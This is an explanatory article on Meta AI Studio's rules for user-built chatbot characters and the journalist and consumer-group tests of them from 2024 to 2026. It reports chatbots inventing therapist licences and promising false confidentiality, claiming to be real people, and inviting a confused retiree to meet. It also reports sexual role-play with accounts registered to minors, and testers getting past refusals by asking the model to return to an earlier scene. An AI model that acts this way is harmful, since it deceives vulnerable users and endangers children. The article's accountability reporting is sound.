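# Meta AI Studio's Rules for User-Built AI Characters, 2024 to 2026

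## The product and its written rules at launch, July 2024

AI Studio is a tool from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. It allowed people to build a chatbot without programming, give it a name, a face and a manner of talking, and let others chat with it. Meta began rolling it out in the United States on 29 July 2024 and promised in its launch announcement, *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024), that building one took "no tech skills". The characters ran on Llama 3.1, Meta's large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to users). Meta ended the creation and editing of characters on 10 August 2026, though existing ones stayed online.

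A member of the public wrote the character, and Meta's model wrote what the character told people. Most of what Meta published in 2024 concerned the characters people wrote, and rules for those do not automatically apply to the model's replies.

### Characters, creator AIs and Meta's own bots

One of the two products Meta announced was the AI character, which anyone could build and which could be more or less anything. Meta's examples included a guide to local dining customs by the chef Marc Murphy and a talking stress ball for bad days at work. Builders could keep a character private, share it with followers and friends, or let anyone find it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web.

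A creator AI was narrower than a character, which did not need to represent anyone. Instagram creators could set up creator AIs as extensions of themselves to answer fans' direct messages and story replies. The AI drew on the creator's Instagram content and a list of topics to avoid and links to share. The creator could use a dashboard to turn automatic replies on or off and choose who received them. The music distributor RouteNote noted that the feature required a professional account.

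Meta also built some bots itself. In autumn 2023 it announced characters based on celebrities, including Snoop Dogg and Tom Brady, which Sternlicht (2023) tested for Fortune. It also created the accounts that Ma (2025) wrote about in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*. Meta AI is a separate product, the company's general assistant, available inside Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

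Neither Meta's announcement of AI Studio nor the builders' guide issued with it gives a minimum age for users. The best evidence dates from nine months later. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*, from 29 April 2025, reports that accounts registered to under-18s got an error page while adults could still use the tool. The block followed a newspaper investigation in which characters had talked about sex with accounts registered to children. Teens could therefore reach at least some characters before that week, though this does not establish the age rule at launch.

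### A homework tutor, from idea to publication

The builders' guide, Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), is dated July 2024 and goes through the process screen by screen. Suppose that a retired teacher wants to make a maths tutor for thirteen-year-olds. (The tutor is invented, but the Handbook does list study helpers among its suggestions, one of them named Grade Hacker.)

She starts from a template or a blank page and types a short description of who the tutor is and what it does. The description could be up to 1,000 characters long when the Consumer Federation of America, an association of nonprofit consumer groups, went through the same screens for a complaint to regulators, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025). The software uses the description to generate a name, a tagline and four candidate avatars, all of which she can change. The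 avatar can be a cartoon, an animal or a photorealistic human. One of the Handbook's sample prompts asks for a man in his seventies in an old basketball jersey, standing at a chalkboard.

The next screen takes three pieces of text that shape the character's behaviour. A fuller description covers what the character is, and the instructions cover how it behaves, such as "limits answers to two sentences" or "asks the pupil to try a step before showing it". Meta recommended firm statements, preferably in the third person, and advised against "please" and "thank you" because "the AI won't mind". The example responses are sample dialogue for the model to imitate, so if the teacher wants the tutor to praise effort before correcting a mistake, she can write an example of it doing so. She can try each change as she makes it in a test chat alongside.

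Builders entered topics to avoid in the same boxes. To keep the tutor from discussing dating, the teacher could write "You REFUSE to discuss dating" in the instructions and add an example response in which the tutor declines or returns to fractions. This optional step was the closest thing builders had to a safety control. Meta's stated reasons for using it were sponsorship conflicts and "sensitive cultural/social issues"; the Handbook does not mention the age of the person chatting.

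The next settings were a welcome message of a line or two, some suggested opening questions, and the tutor's capabilities. Image generation on request and long-term memory were on by default. If a pupil mentioned that she was failing algebra and that her parents were separating, the tutor could bring up either fact in a later conversation. Pupils could view the stored details or delete them by typing a command. The teacher could also switch on web search, then in beta, and "dynamic" image generation, which let the tutor send pictures unprompted.

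Last, she chooses "Only Me", "Close Friends" or "Everyone" as the audience. If she chooses "Everyone", she also decides whether strangers can discover the tutor on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and whether it appears on her Instagram profile. For "Close Friends" or "Everyone", she presses "Publish", which sends the tutor to a review queue. Meta notifies her when it goes live. If Meta rejects it, the Handbook advises her to read the policies page.

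The Handbook gives no time limit for the review and no list of checks, and it does not specify whether a person or a program did the checking.

Publishing a character put it in the review queue, so "Only Me" characters, which did not have to be published, skipped that review. A user could build a character that Meta would have refused to publish and keep talking to it privately. Another filter may have caught some of these characters. In January 2025 a Meta spokesperson mentioned measures to detect forbidden characters at "creation and publication", but the Handbook describes no check on private ones.

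When a builder edited a published character, the new version went back for approval, and the last published version kept running in the meantime. This stopped builders from getting a harmless character approved and then swapping in something else. It also meant that a teacher who rewrote a tutor that gave bad answers had to leave the faulty version available to pupils until the correction was approved.

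When Meta did review a character, it did so before that version went live. The Handbook includes no step for reviewing the conversations that followed.

### The public rules, layer by layer

The broadest of the written rules were the Meta AI Terms of Service, a contract that binds everyone who uses or builds Meta's chatbots. The terms were in place by launch, since Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024), dated 22 July 2024, supplement them. The wording most relevant to characters comes from a later copy, which Consumer Federation of America staff consulted in May 2025 and quoted. Section 1.B of that copy barred users from using the chatbots, or allowing others to use them, to "solicit professional advice (including but not limited to medical, financial, or legal advice)". It also barred users from using them to "deceive or mislead others".

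At some point, a revision dropped the word "psychological" from the list of professions, according to Somantix Ledger's *Meta AI Privacy Policy*, an entry on a site that tracks legal documents. The May 2025 quotation also lacks the word, so it is unclear whether the launch version named psychological advice, though "including but not limited to" would arguably cover it anyway. The terms also covered sexual material. An undated guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists it as one kind of AI-generated content that the terms treat as unacceptable.

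Both of the quoted bans are addressed to users. A pupil who asked the maths tutor to diagnose her headaches would herself be soliciting medical advice. The words "allow others" extend the ban to a builder who publishes a character that invites such questions, but the clause does not forbid the model to answer them. The clause was also hard to reconcile with Meta's own Handbook, which proposed "personal advice" characters for people who wanted somewhere "to just vent or get support". A builder could reasonably have been unsure when such support counted as professional advice.

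Few users are likely to have read these rules closely. When the Consumer Federation of America tested the service in 2025, its testers accepted the terms by clicking "continue" to enter a chat.

The second layer, the AI Studio policies, governed which characters users could build and publish. The Handbook links to them, but knowledge of their content comes from press reports of January 2025, some five months after launch, and the original text may have differed. Nor do the policies appear in Meta's *Other policies*, the company's index of its additional rules, as it stood in November 2026. According to Futurism, they ruled out:

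- living people, and dead people unless they had been dead for more than 100 years;
- religious figures and leaders;
- fictional characters from copyright-protected films, books or games;
- known terrorists, mass murderers and hate groups, along with other violent or explicit figures and topics.

ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler*, which summarizes an NBC News report on the same policies, adds that the ban on real people applied only to those depicted "without their consent". This version fits the product better, since a creator AI is a bot of a living person who has consented.

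Under these rules, the teacher could model the tutor on Isaac Newton, who died in 1727, but not on Albert Einstein, who died in 1955, or on Hermione Granger. An invented Professor Fraction was allowed, but few of the reported rules cover invented characters. Most concern whom a character depicts, which a reviewer can judge from a name, an avatar and a description. Neither report mentions a rule against giving an invented person an invented professional licence.

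The Community Standards, Meta's general content rules for its platforms, applied on top of both layers. A May 2026 copy of Meta's *Policies* page applies them "to all types of content, including AI-generated content". This is the usual approach in the industry. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms, found eight platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, that separately emphasize that AI-generated posts must comply with the existing rules for user content.

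The surviving detail on sexual content again comes from later copies of Meta's rules, which Meta revises often. Meta's *Adult Sexual Solicitation and Sexually Explicit Language*, as of August 2026, prohibits offering or asking for sexual encounters, including "sex chats or conversations". It also prohibits graphic descriptions of genitals, arousal or sexual encounters, except in humour and satire. It allows merely suggestive language about sexual encounters, but only adults may see it. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, as of October 2026, calls for removing AI-generated images of nudity and sexual activity, whether or not they look photographic, with exceptions for some medical and educational material. The same page preserves older, undated versions, several of which barred sexual description that went "beyond mere mention", so a limit on explicit text predates the 2026 wording.

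The rule is much stricter for minors. Meta's standard on child sexual exploitation, in force in March 2026, covers "content, activity, or interactions" that sexually exploit children. It prohibits sexualizing children and anything that "constitutes or facilitates inappropriate interactions with children". It also applies to non-real depictions with a human likeness, including AI-generated content and fictional characters. On a plain reading, the standard prohibits both a tutor that flirts with a thirteen-year-old and a character written as a sexualized child for an adult to talk to.

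### Labels and notices

Meta's launch promise about disclosure applied only to creator AIs. Meta wrote that their responses were "clearly labeled, so there's full transparency for fans", and the message button on a participating creator's profile carried a sparkle icon. Without the label, a fan who wrote to a creator and got an answer under the creator's name would assume that the creator had typed it.

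The announcement made no such promise for user-built characters. By spring 2025 these characters carried a notice, which the Consumer Federation of America recorded: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate. Learn More". It appeared when a user first opened a chat, then scrolled out of sight once the first few messages had filled the screen, and nothing replaced it. A pupil could learn from this notice that software was writing the tutor's messages and that some might be wrong, but not whether the tutor had the qualifications it claimed or whether anyone else could read what she typed. By then Character.AI, a rival service, had put a more specific warning on its most popular therapist character, stating that the character was neither a real person nor a licensed professional.

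The label and the notice were both part of Meta's interface, so in practice the duty to disclose fell mostly on Meta rather than the builder. The Terms forbade builders to deceive others, and the Handbook's promotion tips advised them to be honest about what a character could do, but no step required the teacher to write "I am an AI" into the tutor's welcome message. The *AI Disclosures* of July 2024 deal with users who generate pictures of themselves, and do not add such a requirement.

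### Rules for builders and rules for replies

The Community Standards are the only public rules that could plausibly govern a character's replies as well as its design, but they fit a chat poorly. They developed around posts, where a user publishes something and Meta can remove it or penalize the account. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that Meta's platforms promise to act against AI-generated content and its creator as they would against any other violation. In a chat with the maths tutor, it is not obvious who the creator of an offending sentence is. The pupil typed a question, the teacher wrote some instructions months earlier, and Llama generated the sentence. The Consumer Federation of America pointed out that people who build characters "do not control how the LLM functions" and have little say over its output.

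Meta had rules for the model itself in an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", but the public learned of them only when Reuters reported on a leaked copy in August 2025. In July 2024, a teacher building a tutor could look up whether she was allowed to base it on Einstein, but she had no comparable way to find out what Meta would let the tutor write to a child. If the tutor told a pupil that it was a licensed psychologist, though nothing in its instructions suggested this, the teacher would have had nothing to correct under the reported AI Studio policies.

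## Tests by journalists and consumer groups, January to June 2025

### Banned characters that passed review

In January 2025 NBC News examined user-built characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp and found about two dozen that AI Studio's policies prohibited. According to ARPU, they included Taylor Swift, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Harry Potter, Muhammad and Adolf Hitler. Strangers could find and chat with them, so each should have passed Meta's review before publication. Futurism reported that Meta had promoted this review as a defence against "inaccurate, offensive, or otherwise objectionable" replies.

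Some builders had changed a name slightly. "Taylor Swif" had a picture of a brunette woman playing a guitar, and its opening message used the correct spelling, Taylor Swift. It had exchanged more than 2,000 messages with Instagram users. A misspelling might get past a filter that looks for exact names, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a character called "Jesus Christ" also went live. Another, "Jes", had a picture of Jesus, wrote only in Spanish, and had exchanged over 644,000 messages. A reviewer could have easily settled most of these cases from the name and picture.

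Meta removed the characters that NBC had pointed out, but others depicting the same figures stayed up. A spokesperson said that the company was improving its detection and that users could report characters they suspected of breaking the rules. NBC's two dozen characters can't be used to calculate a failure rate without figures for how many characters Meta had approved or rejected.

NBC also noted that many popular characters offered romance. One, presented as a girl obsessed with the user, opened by asking whether he was looking for company. The reported persona bans did not cover invented girlfriends. According to the essay *How Dr. Strange entered my DMs*, Fast Company reported in February on suggestive AI Studio characters, some designed to be underage.

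### The Wall Street Journal's conversations

The Wall Street Journal published the largest test, *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users*, on 26 April 2025. After hearing of concerns inside Meta, its reporters held hundreds of conversations over several months, starting in January. They varied the scenario and the user's age, and used some accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

Meta AI, the company's general assistant, engaged in sexual role-play with those accounts, even when the tester began by stating an age and a school grade. It routinely worked the user's age into the story. It often refused at first or steered the scene towards something innocent, such as building a snowman, but the reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

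Meta AI could also speak in the voices of celebrities, including the actors Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler John Cena, under deals worth up to seven figures. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Meta had assured the celebrities it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. In one test, Meta AI used Cena's voice in a sexual scenario with a user who had identified as a 14-year-old girl. It also used the voices to talk about romantic encounters as characters the actors had played, such as Bell's Princess Anna from *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorized this and demanded that Meta stop.

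In another conversation, the tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in on Cena with a 17-year-old fan. The reply described Cena being arrested for statutory rape and losing his career. The Journal took this as a sign that the model was aware the behaviour was wrong and illegal. A more modest reading is that the model could describe the legal consequences when asked but still played the scene.

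The Journal reviewed user-built characters that Meta had approved and was recommending as "popular". The vast majority went along with sexual scenarios with adults, and some of the characters it tested posed as children. One, presented as a 12-year-old boy, assured a tester who had identified himself as an adult man that it would not tell its parents they were dating. Another, presented as a schoolgirl and given a sexualized name, steered conversations towards sex. The Journal gave Meta transcripts of the schoolgirl character's conversations in February, and the character was still available two months later.

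The characters could also use what Meta knew about the person chatting. A character presented as a high-school junior told a reporter based in Oakland, California, that it was from Oakland too, and suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. After he said he was 43 and asked it to direct the story, it produced a romantic scenario set in its bedroom.

The Journal wrote in its summary that both Meta AI and user-built characters would hold sexual conversations with underage users. In its detailed examples, the accounts registered to children were talking to Meta AI, while the examples with user-built characters mostly involved adults talking to a character that posed as a minor. Different checks applied to the two problems. Meta AI had no outside builder and did not go through AI Studio review, so only Meta's own training and filters could prevent it from having these conversations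 with children. The schoolgirl character had a name that a reviewer could read before approving it, and the 2026 wording of Meta's child exploitation standard would prohibit the character.

### The exemption for romantic role-play

Some of this followed from Meta's decision to exempt romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, which people familiar with the decision described to the Journal. They said the change began with a 2023 contest at Defcon, a hacker conference, where participants tried to make chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was far less likely to do so than its rivals, but it was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta subsequently loosened its restrictions, and the exemption was one of the changes.

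Staff warned that the exemption would give adults access to sexualized underage characters and children access to bots that would engage in sexual fantasy. One employee wrote in an internal note that in multiple tests the model broke its rules "within a few prompts", even after the user had said they were 13. Another argued that Meta should not try out such relationships with bots on young people while the effects on mental health were largely unknown. Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention companionship or romantic role-play.

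Because Zuckerberg's position ruled out ending romantic conversations altogether, safety staff instead lobbied to stop characters from posing as minors and to keep underage users away from bots capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg initially vetoed a proposal to limit companion bots to older teens. Late in 2024, after more senior executives had joined the effort, he approved barring registered teen accounts from user-built characters, according to employees and documents from the time.

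A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. The Journal's account of these discussions relies largely on unnamed sources, but Meta was also publicly arguing for looser limits. According to 404 Media, Ella Irwin, Meta's head of generative AI safety, described an "overcorrection" in AI guardrails in March 2025 and said that many companies were rolling some of them back. Irwin was talking about freedom of expression, not romance or teenagers.

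### Meta's objection and its fixes

Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and unrepresentative. Its spokesman called the use described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who wanted to "spend hours manipulating our products". Nusca noted in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things sexual* (2025) that the company did not deny the chatbots' behaviour.

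Meta put sexual content at 0.02% (one in 5,000) of the responses that users under 18 received through Meta AI and AI Studio over 30 days, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025).

Meta had a point about frequency, because reporters who look for failures, even over hundreds of conversations, can't show how often an ordinary teenager runs into one. But the percentage is hard to interpret without the total number of responses. If teens had received 100 million responses that month (an invented number), 20,000 of them would have been sexual. The percentage also averages over everything teens used the products for, including homework, so it doesn't show what happened when a teenager started a romantic conversation, which is what the Journal tested.

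The claim that such use was hypothetical is weaker, because people familiar with the work told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was the main way people used Meta's AI personas. The employee who wrote "within a few prompts" was also describing something much quicker than hours of manipulation.

Meta changed the products anyway. It made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teens, which refused to go beyond kissing, and it sharply curbed explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Some user-built characters that had presented themselves as underage began to call themselves "ageless", though they sometimes still claimed to be underage. Adults could continue romantic role-play with Meta AI and with user-built characters, including characters that described themselves as high-school aged.

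Shortly before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often allowed such role-play with users who said they were underage. The most likely explanation is that the teen version depended on the age registered to the account. If so, a fourteen-year-old who had signed up with an adult's birthday would still have got the adult assistant, even if they told it their real age.

### What teen accounts could still reach

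On 29 April, three days after the Journal's report, 404 Media found that AI Studio was blocked for under-18 accounts. Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media's request for comment. Zuckerberg had reportedly approved a ban on user-built characters months earlier, so the Journal's report may have sped up the block rather than caused it.

People created and discovered characters on the AI Studio page, but according to the Journal, user-built characters were also accessible through the apps' messaging features. 404 Media did not report testing that route or any chats that teens had already started. Meta AI remained open to everyone aged 13 and over.

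Evidence from later in the year suggests that the April block did not shut teens out of every character. In August, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, reported that teens could message Meta AI directly or use versions of it that acted like companions. At the end of that month, Meta was restricting minors' access to problematic characters, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025).

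A later Meta help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, lists restrictions for under-18s that remove "entry points to AI Studio" and new chats with AIs, leaving teens with only Meta AI. After April 2025, then, a teen account could use Meta AI and could probably still chat with some characters. It is not established which user-built characters these included.

### Characters that claimed to be therapists

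Also on 29 April, 404 Media published *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, for which a reporter spent weeks talking to therapy characters on AI Studio, some made by other users and some by the reporter. When the reporter pressed them for credentials, most cited invented licence numbers, degrees and even private practices. One said that everything they discussed was "completely confidential". It later gave its licence number as LP94372, claimed a doctorate and more than ten years' experience with depression and anxiety, and offered to help the reporter verify the number with a professional body.

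AI Studio could create a character's name and picture from a one-word description. When eWeek entered "Therapist", the tool generated a character named "Mindful Maven", with a picture of a smiling middle-aged woman.

The Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups took the matter to regulators in a complaint dated 10 June 2025. They addressed it to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and to attorneys general and mental health licensing boards across the country. The complaint covers both Meta and Character.AI. On Meta, the Consumer Federation of America listed these characters among the results for "licensed therapist":

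| Character on Meta | Interactions |
|---|---|
| "therapy: your trusted ear, always here" | 2 million |
| "therapist: I will help" | 1.3 million |
| "Your virtual therapist: talk away your worries" | 952,000 |
| "Therapist bestie: your trusted guide for all things cool" | 133,000 |

That makes about 4.4 million interactions. The number of people behind them would be much smaller, since one long conversation can produce many interactions.

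The federation's staff tested "therapyy", which they described as the most popular therapy character on Meta. When asked about its licences, the character gave details for Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and then for 33 other jurisdictions. The first three were places where the tester had lived or where their device regularly was, though the complaint does not establish that the model had access to this information. The character also offered a "secure link" to verify its credentials, but the linked page did not exist.

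The character also falsely said that the conversation was confidential and protected under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Meta's privacy policies let the company use what it collected for advertising and product development and share it with third parties. The chat appeared in the same inbox as messages from friends and family, and the AI notice soon scrolled out of view.

The groups argued that Meta was breaking its own terms on professional advice and deception. Those clauses bind users, so the groups' stronger argument is that Meta knew these characters were popular and kept promoting them. In the complaint, they proposed that Meta bar such characters, restrict what they could answer, or at least have them answer truthfully when asked about licences and confidentiality. They noted that ChatGPT did not claim such a licence.

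The complaint also addressed a likely defence under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for content provided by others. The groups argued that the characters fell outside its protection because the people who built them did not control their replies.

The consumer groups' best example was a "Trauma therapist" character that they had built and described as unlicensed. It still claimed to be licensed in North Carolina and gave a number that did not appear in the state board's register. They ran this test on Character.AI, although 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* says it was on Meta. The nearest equivalent on Meta is a therapist character that 404 Media's reporter had built, which also gave a licence number.

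On 6 June four Democratic senators, Cory Booker, Peter Welch, Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla, wrote to Meta that their staff had independently replicated many of 404 Media's results. They urged the company to investigate and to limit the deception. By then Meta had changed something, and several of the characters 404 Media had tested in April refused to give licence numbers when it retested them the same day, according to its article *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*. One said that it had been practising on a provisional licence that had since expired, and did not mention that it was a chatbot.

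The fix seems to have depended on particular words. In response to the phrase "licensed therapist", even a character called "Mafia CEO" gave the same scripted reply, which said it had no licence and offered to talk through the user's feelings. The following Monday, the reporter's own therapist character still sent its licence number. It would not list its "credentials", but it described its "extensive training" when asked what qualified it to help.

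In April, Meta refused to answer several of 404 Media's questions, including whether it moderated the therapy conversations and whether they were confidential. In June, it acknowledged a request for comment but did not comment on the record.

### The first official letters

The first letters from officials were about the sexual conversations. On 29 April, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025), a Republican and a Democrat who sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act in the Senate, wrote to Zuckerberg about the Journal's findings. They called on Meta to stop deploying chatbots that could have any sexual or romantic conversation with minors. This demand went further than Meta's own fix, which still allowed kissing scenes on teen accounts. They also requested documents by 13 May showing how Meta made decisions about developing and overseeing the chatbots, including all relevant internal and external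 communications.

On 27 May the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and representatives of 27 other states' attorneys general offices wrote to Meta's chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead. They also relied on the Journal's reporting, and added that some of them prosecuted sexual crimes against children. They put six questions to Meta, with answers due by 10 June:

- whether it had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play;
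- whether any such role-play was still available on its platforms;
- whether it was available to users under 18;
- whether it was available with characters that identified as under 18;
- whether Meta intended to end access for users under 18;
- whether Meta intended to end role-play involving characters that identified as under 18.

The last question also covered adult accounts, where Meta still allowed role-play with high-school-aged characters. All six questions were about "Meta AI", a name that in the letter meant both the assistant and user-built characters. The questions did not cover how a sexualized schoolgirl character had passed Meta's review.

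## The leaked internal standards and further tests, August 2025

The attorneys general had asked Meta in May whether users under 18 could have romantic role-play with its chatbots. A leaked copy of Meta's internal Content Risk Standards provided part of the answer. Reuters reported on the document on 14 August 2025 in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had begun the work at The Wall Street Journal.

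### How the standards sorted replies

The document ran to more than 200 pages and covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, among those who had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. Employees and contractors used the document when building and training the models.

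Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that an entry in the document could give a sample prompt, an acceptable reply, and the reason it was acceptable. "Acceptable" meant that staff would not intervene to change the model if it produced such a reply. According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

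The entries on images made fine distinctions. The model had to refuse to draw Taylor Swift naked. If a user asked for her topless with her hands covering her breasts, it could instead draw her holding an enormous fish. For the prompt "kids fighting", a picture of a boy punching a girl was acceptable, but a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another was not.

Some of the rules on text were looser. The model could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection if it added a note that the claim was untrue. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics, which allowed the model to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

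The standards barred Meta AI from giving definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice with wording such as "I recommend". But they allowed a reply that recommended healing crystals for advanced colon cancer, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". In its public terms, Meta told users not to seek professional advice from the chatbots.

### The line on children

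The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual". The role-play lines they deemed acceptable with a minor described kissing and physical intimacy. A chatbot could also praise a child's attractiveness, and in one sample prompt the child gave an age of eight.

Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, reported two limits: the model could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and it could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. The standards therefore mainly prohibited explicit content and permitted romantic chats with a child. The age limit in the first rule is odd because Meta's chatbots were open to users from 13, so the rule expressly protected only children who were not supposed to be using them.

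Meta's public standard on child exploitation, at least in its 2026 wording, is much stricter than the leaked internal standards. An adult user who sent a child the sample replies would very likely break it. Horwitz told Hendrix that there would be "no doubt" about a human who wrote to a child this way.

The 2026 wording doesn't prove what the public rules required in August 2025. But Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters at the time that the company's policies prohibited "content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors", so by Meta's own account the internal examples contradicted its policies.

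### Meta's explanation

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". In a statement to The Verge, which TechYes reposted in *Meta ai rules chatbots romantic minors*, he distinguished the policies from hundreds of examples and notes by teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios".

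This is possible, because people who approve a 200-page document may miss a bad example. But the entry about the eight-year-old also included a reason, worded as a general rule about what was acceptable, so it is hard to read as a stray note. The passages also roughly matched the product, since the teen version of Meta AI still allowed kissing scenes.

In January 2026, Stone disputed a Reuters headline about Zuckerberg by citing an internal document, which Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) quotes. According to the document, Zuckerberg believed that AI companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with young people. Stone offered this as a defence, but it sets about the same limit as the leaked standards. It does not show that Zuckerberg had seen or approved the examples in those standards.

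Stone did not say who had added the notes or how long they had been there. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent, and Meta declined to release the revised document. Other passages Reuters had flagged remained, including those that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. In September, Senator Markey (2025) was still asking Meta how examples got into the standards and who approved them.

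### Hosting content and producing it

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how platforms regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. She said the law had not settled the matter, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

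Meta usually defends leaving speech up by arguing that removing a post silences the user who wrote it. When Meta AI writes a paragraph on the supposed inferiority of Black people, a user has asked for it, but Meta trained the model and chose which replies to accept. Hendrix pointed out in the interview that some civil society groups argue that chatbot output can still carry the expression of builders and users, and that users have a right to receive it.

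User-built characters combine the two cases, since Meta hosts the builder's description and produces the replies. A builder who describes a character as a flirtatious pirate is responsible for that persona, but not for Meta's decision to let the model keep flirting when the user is thirteen.

Meta's rules for the model were sometimes stricter than its rules for users. Horwitz thought a user could probably post a fan image of Swift with exaggerated breasts, which the standards forbade Meta AI to generate.

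### A character that said it was real

The standards did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them, according to a second Reuters story published the same day, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). The story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey who had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused and got lost in his own neighbourhood.

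He had been chatting on Messenger with "Big sis Billie". Meta built this character itself, so the AI Studio policies and the review of user-built characters were not involved. Billie was a variant of a persona that Meta had launched in autumn 2023 with the model and television personality Kendall Jenner. Meta deleted the original within a year but kept a version with a different face.

The whole transcript is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romantic role-play. The chatbot said it had feelings for him beyond "sisterly love" and proposed a visit. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it said yes. It later gave him a New York address and a door code. On 25 March 2025, he fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train to New York, injuring his head and neck, and he died three days later.

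The chat opened with the same AI notice that Meta shows in chats with user-built characters, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the character's name in small type. The character's picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

The chatbot did not cause the fall itself, and Wongbandue's illness clearly made him easier to mislead. His daughter's narrower complaint was that he would probably not have believed someone was waiting for him if the character had not claimed to be real. A rule requiring characters to answer truthfully when asked whether they were real would have covered this case, as well as the therapist characters that invented careers and private practices.

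Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas still flirted, suggested meetings unprompted and told users they were real. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre worried that policymakers would focus on age limits, which do not protect vulnerable adults.

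### Celebrity chatbots and the parody exception

On 29 August Reuters reported on dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and other celebrities without permission. Users had built many of them with Meta's tool. A product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two Swift "parodies", according to the story as carried by KSL, *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*.

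Over several weeks of testing by Reuters, the characters often insisted that they were the real actors and singers. They also routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet. When asked for intimate pictures, the adult characters generated photorealistic images of the celebrities in bathtubs or lingerie. One public, user-built character depicted a 16-year-old film actor. When asked for a picture at the beach, it generated a lifelike image of him shirtless.

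The Meta employee's chatbots had recorded more than 10 million interactions. That total includes her non-celebrity characters, such as a dominatrix, but not the dozens of chatbots that other people made. Stone said the employee had built hers for product testing, though they were open to the public. Meta removed them soon after Reuters began trying them.

Stone conceded that Meta's tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and he blamed the lingerie images on the company's failures to enforce its rules. He defended the characters themselves, saying that Meta prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed a celebrity character if the company had labelled it a parody.

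This does not fit the AI Studio ban on real people as the press reported it in January. Neither ARPU nor Futurism mentioned an exception for parody, and Meta had removed the "Taylor Swif" character. Meta may have changed the policy between January and August, or it may have been applying an exception that was missing from the reported rules.

Even if the exception existed, it would not cover everything Reuters found. Some characters had no parody label, and others had one but told users they were the real celebrity, which defeats the purpose of the label. Shortly before publication, Meta deleted about a dozen characters, including labelled ones, and Stone declined to say why.

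A label may not provide legal protection either. California prohibits using someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage, with exceptions for work that is entirely new. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the chatbots qualified, because they simply used the stars' images.

### Common Sense Media's tests with teen accounts

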